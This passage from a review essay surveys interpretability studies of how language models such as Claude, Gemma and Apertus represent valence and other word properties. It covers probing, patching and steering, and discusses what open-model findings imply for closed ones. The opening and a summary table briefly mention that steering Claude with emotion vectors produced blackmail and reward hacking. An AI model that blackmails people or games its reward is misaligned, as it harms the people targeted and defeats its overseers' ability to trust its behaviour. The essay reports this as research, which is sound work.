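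So emotion vectors can change what Claude does, but blackmail is very different from rating a word. The correlation of 0.81 is between the axis and people's ratings, not Claude's. Neither result shows that Claude uses the axis when it is asked how pleasant the word *holiday* is.

### The same axis in open models

Hollowell repeated the analysis on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has had no instruction tuning, using new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axis correlated with human valence ratings at 0.72. With only 45 words, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Claude's 0.81 may be due to chance. The second axis correlated with arousal at 0.67, but only in the later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated.

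Hollowell also checked how much of the structure was there before the first layer, when the model has only looked up a fixed embedding for each token. When Hollowell averaged these embeddings over each story, the main axis already correlated with valence at 0.48. The emotions were also arranged much as in the later layers, with a similarity of 0.88, where 1 means identical. Part of the valence axis therefore reflects which words appear in happy and unhappy stories, rather than how Gemma combines them. The correlation for arousal was only 0.18 at this stage, so the layers contribute far more to it.

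*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports valence correlations for two smaller models, as high as 0.83 for Gemma 4 E4B and 0.76 for the fully open Apertus 8B. These figures aren't strictly comparable with Claude's, because the team used a different set of human ratings and reported the result from the best layer. They also had only nine stories per emotion from each of the two models. The arousal correlations depended a good deal on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.45 with Gemma's stories but no more than 0.21 with Apertus's.

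The valence axis appeared at different depths in different models. In Apertus, the main axis was almost uncorrelated with valence in the first half of the 32 layers, but the correlation passed 0.60 at layer 21. In Gemma 4, the correlation peaked by layer 16 of 42 and then fell sharply, and with one set of stories it was close to zero by layer 18. The arrangement of the emotions stayed fairly similar from layer to layer, so valence may have stopped being the direction along which they differed most without Gemma losing the information.

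Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, studied word norms instead of stories. They trained probes to predict 58 word properties from every layer of ten open models, including gpt-oss-20b. Five of the models generate text, and the other five are encoders, such as BERT, which represent a text without continuing it. The study compared each probe's performance with that of a control probe trained on shuffled norms.

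Probes predicted word frequency best from early layers, and concreteness and valence best from later ones. The properties peaked in a similar order across models, with rank correlations above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type. How sharply they peaked varied much more. In Qwen3-32B, the information was easiest to read in a narrow band of middle layers, while in RoBERTa it was spread widely across layers.

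Presenting words alone or in sentences also affected the apparent depth, changing the results about as much as switching to another model did. Some of the differences in depth between studies may therefore come from how researchers collected the activations. This may also explain why Ghosh and Jiang place concreteness in the early layers. An equally plausible explanation is that a probe can detect concreteness from the early layers onward but detects it best in later ones.

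### Changing valence inside a model

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) patched activations in three small models from the Llama and Qwen families to find where valence affects their output. One neutral prompt mentions an email about a PhD program. Into the model's run on that prompt, Venkatesh copied activations from a prompt in which the program accepts the writer and, separately, from one in which it rejects the writer. Venkatesh then measured the average log-probability of next words such as *congratulations* minus that of words such as *noted* and *sorry*.

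Good news had its peak effect 53 to 66% of the way through the network, and bad news at 14 to 27%. Venkatesh suggests that words such as *rejected* may be easy to recognise early, while good news takes more context to interpret. However, the early peak is hard to interpret because Venkatesh defines the peak as the layer with the maximum change in score, and bad news should lower the score. If the analysis looked for the largest *rise* in both cases, the early peak wouldn't show where bad news has its effect.

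Steering gave a clearer result. When Venkatesh added the good-news direction to 50 neutral prompts, the predicted next words became more positive for 92 to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removed a valence direction from two models. The direction was the main axis of the average activations for eight emotions and a neutral category, each represented by about 50 short texts. Without it, Qwen3-8B's accuracy in classifying sentences as positive or negative fell from 88% to 50%, no better than guessing, while Llama-3-8B's fell by only 5.5 percentage points. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one point on average. Both models therefore used information along the valence direction, but Llama evidently could also use other information.

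Adding Radwan's direction during text generation steered Llama and Mistral models but not Qwen or Gemma models. Venkatesh did shift two Qwen models, but derived the direction from different prompts and tested only its effect on the next word. So it is unclear whether the model families differ or Radwan's direction was unsuitable for some of them.

### Steering a numerical rating

The closest anyone has come to explaining a rating concerns general statements, not single words. People accept *Lions have manes* but reject *Lions are male*, although more lions are male than have manes. An earlier study by Ryu and colleagues had modelled people's ratings of such statements, on a scale from −3 (reject) to +3 (accept), as

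rating = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

where P is prevalence, the percentage chance that a member of the kind has the property. C is cue validity, rated from −3 to +3, which measures how far the property points to that kind and not a related one. If P is 10, raising C from 0 to 2 adds 2.1 points to the rating. If P is 90, it adds only 0.5. A rare property can therefore support a general statement if it is distinctive, as in *Mosquitoes carry malaria*.

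In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues had twelve models rate generic statements, along with prevalence, cue validity and four other factors. For most of the models, prevalence and cue validity were related to acceptance in the same direction as for people, though less clearly. The best predictor of acceptance was usually whether the model judged the statement to be true. Some theories hold that people accept generics more readily when the property is striking, such as carrying a disease, but the models showed no such effect.

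The team then looked for a direction for each factor in six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed activations along each direction while a model read the question, and measured how much the model's probability-weighted rating changed. Pushing one unit along the truth direction raised the rating by 0.59 to 2.50 points, depending on the model. Pushing along a random direction changed it by at most 0.11 points.

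Abassy and colleagues tested whether a direction raised the ratings only because it encoded a high number. They included a factor they call overreach, which is how far a statement claims more than it should, and gave its scale the same numbers as the acceptance scale. A push towards more overreach lowered the acceptance rating in all six models, so the directions carried something about what the factors mean.

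Some edits also stayed within the range found across real statements. Moving statements that a model had judged false to the position of true ones along the truth direction raised ratings by up to 1.8 points in five of the six models. For striking properties, such swaps changed ratings by at most 0.07.

This is good causal evidence that information about truth and prevalence influences a numerical rating. But the experiment changed one token's activations at one layer, so it doesn't show how the model estimates prevalence or turns its estimates into a number. Much of the variation in the ratings also remained unexplained. A comparable result for concreteness would be evidence that ratings depend on an internal direction rather than surface cues, but it wouldn't rule out that the model is predicting how human raters would respond.

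*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) patches activations between differently worded versions of a statement that models rate from 1 to 7. Patching of this kind can explain only the difference between two ratings.

| Study | Correlational result | Causal result | Output in the causal test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | valence axis in Claude | steering with emotion vectors | blackmail, reward hacking |
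| Hollowell | valence axis in Gemma 2 | none | none |
| van der Ben and colleagues | valence axis in Gemma 4 and Apertus | none | none |
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | probes for 58 word properties | none | none |
| Chlapanis and colleagues | features that track human ratings | steering with features | listed properties |
| Venkatesh | none | patching and steering | next word |
| Radwan | valence axis in several models | removing and adding a direction | sentiment classification, generated text |
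| Abassy and colleagues | factors that predict ratings | steering and swaps | numerical rating |

### From an open model to a closed one

Suppose researchers had worked out how an open model rates words. To apply the result to GPT-5.4 or Claude, they would need an argument like this:

1. The open model and the closed model give similar ratings.
2. Their developers trained them in similar ways.
3. Models with similar ratings and similar training use similar mechanisms.
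4. So the closed model probably uses the mechanism found in the open one.

Anyone can test the first premise by prompting, and the answer depends on which models one compares. Kello and colleagues found an open model much less human-like than the closed ones. In the 2026 rating task, by contrast, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B came close to GPT-5.4. These are the correlations with human ratings that Chlapanis and colleagues report for the two OpenAI models and the two models they examined with sparse autoencoders:

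| Scales | GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 14 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Senses | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.33 | −0.09 |
| Movement | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Internal states | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Social | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Magnitude | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

GPT-OSS 20B would be a reasonable stand-in for GPT-5.4, although the two differ in some ways that their similar averages don't show. Gemma 3 4B would be a poor one, particularly for sensory ratings, yet it is one of the two models whose features the team studied. Researchers tend to look inside small models because they cost less to run and because few other models have good sparse autoencoders.

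Two models' ratings can match human ratings about equally well and still differ from each other, so it would be better to correlate the models' ratings directly, scale by scale.

The premise about training is harder to check because outsiders don't know how much the two OpenAI models' training data overlap. When Hollowell compared Gemma 2 with Claude, the models differed in family, developer and instruction tuning. That makes their similar valence axes more impressive, but if the axes had differed, the comparison could not have shown why.

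The inference from similar ratings and training to similar mechanisms is the weakest step, although researchers keep finding the same broad structure in different models. A valence axis appears in Claude, two generations of Gemma, and Apertus. Word properties peak in a similar order across ten models, and steering towards truth raised ratings in all six models in which Abassy's team tried it.

However, some of this structure may come from the data rather than from a shared way of processing it. Much of Gemma 2's valence axis was already in its embeddings. Radwan also found a valence axis in an image encoder, which doesn't answer rating questions, and positions on that axis correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of the images. So finding a valence axis in two language models is weak evidence that they produce ratings in the same way.

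The differences in depth are weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because two models could carry out the same steps at different layers, and measured depth varies with the method. Radwan's interventions give more reason to doubt a shared mechanism. Removing the same kind of direction lowered one model's score by almost seven times as many percentage points as another's. Models can evidently contain similar information but depend on it to very different degrees.

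A single model may use more than one mechanism for the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split tasks into variants, such as active and passive sentences, and found a circuit for each. A circuit for one variant often failed to explain how the same model handled another. A model might likewise use different mechanisms to rate *lemon* and *although*, or to rate the same word under different prompts.

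GPT-5.4's activations quite likely contain easily readable information about valence and concreteness, since researchers have found it in nearly every language model where they have looked. It is less certain that GPT-5.4 uses this information in its ratings, and we can infer very little about GPT-5.4 from the layer at which an open model does so. A direct comparison of the kind Sun and Toneva made between networks would need activations from both models.

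Researchers can still use open models to make predictions and test them on closed ones. In the six steered models, realistic changes along the direction for striking properties barely affected the ratings. If a closed model works similarly, its ratings shouldn't depend much on how striking a property is once prevalence and the other factors are taken into account. Abassy's twelve models included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the effect was close to zero in most of the twelve. A mismatch would have counted against a shared mechanism, so a match like this makes one somewhat more plausible.

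### What the owner of a closed model can test

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's internals, but its developer can. Anthropic can record and change Claude's activations, as it did in the studies of emotion, introspection and addition. It could add the valence vector while Claude rates *holiday* and see whether the rating rises, or search the training data for Brysbaert's table. Claude's word ratings remain unexplained because nobody with access has published such a study.

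Outsiders can learn about a closed model's internals in three main ways.

| Route | What outsiders gain | What they still lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published study by the owner | Evidence about the closed model itself | The means to repeat the experiment or choose its question |
| Supervised access | Their own tests on the closed model | Usually the freedom to share everything they used |
| Replication in an open model | Methods and data that anyone can check and extend | Evidence about the closed model |

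Anthropic's emotion study gave outsiders evidence that prompting could not have provided, but they can't fully check it. Anthropic didn't release its code or its stories, or disclose how many layers Claude has, so the two replication teams had to reconstruct parts of the method. Hollowell also noticed that the paper gives slightly inconsistent figures for how much of the variation the main axes explain. Without access to Claude's activations, outsiders can't work out which are right.

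Under supervised access, outsiders could run such checks themselves. Charnock and colleagues mention secure interfaces and tests on the company's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also describes "clean rooms", isolated environments for analysing sensitive information. But most current third-party evaluations have only black-box access, according to the same paper. Companies have also had more reason so far to arrange deep access for safety testing than for psychology, although the same interface could serve both.

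Replications in open models can't confirm a result about Claude. If Hollowell had found no valence axis in Gemma 2, Claude might still have had one. But replications show how far a finding extends, and they can raise questions the original study left open. For example, Hollowell's embedding test raises the question of whether much of Claude's valence axis also exists before the first layer. Anthropic could check this with Hollowell's published method, but outsiders can't, because they don't have Claude's embeddings.
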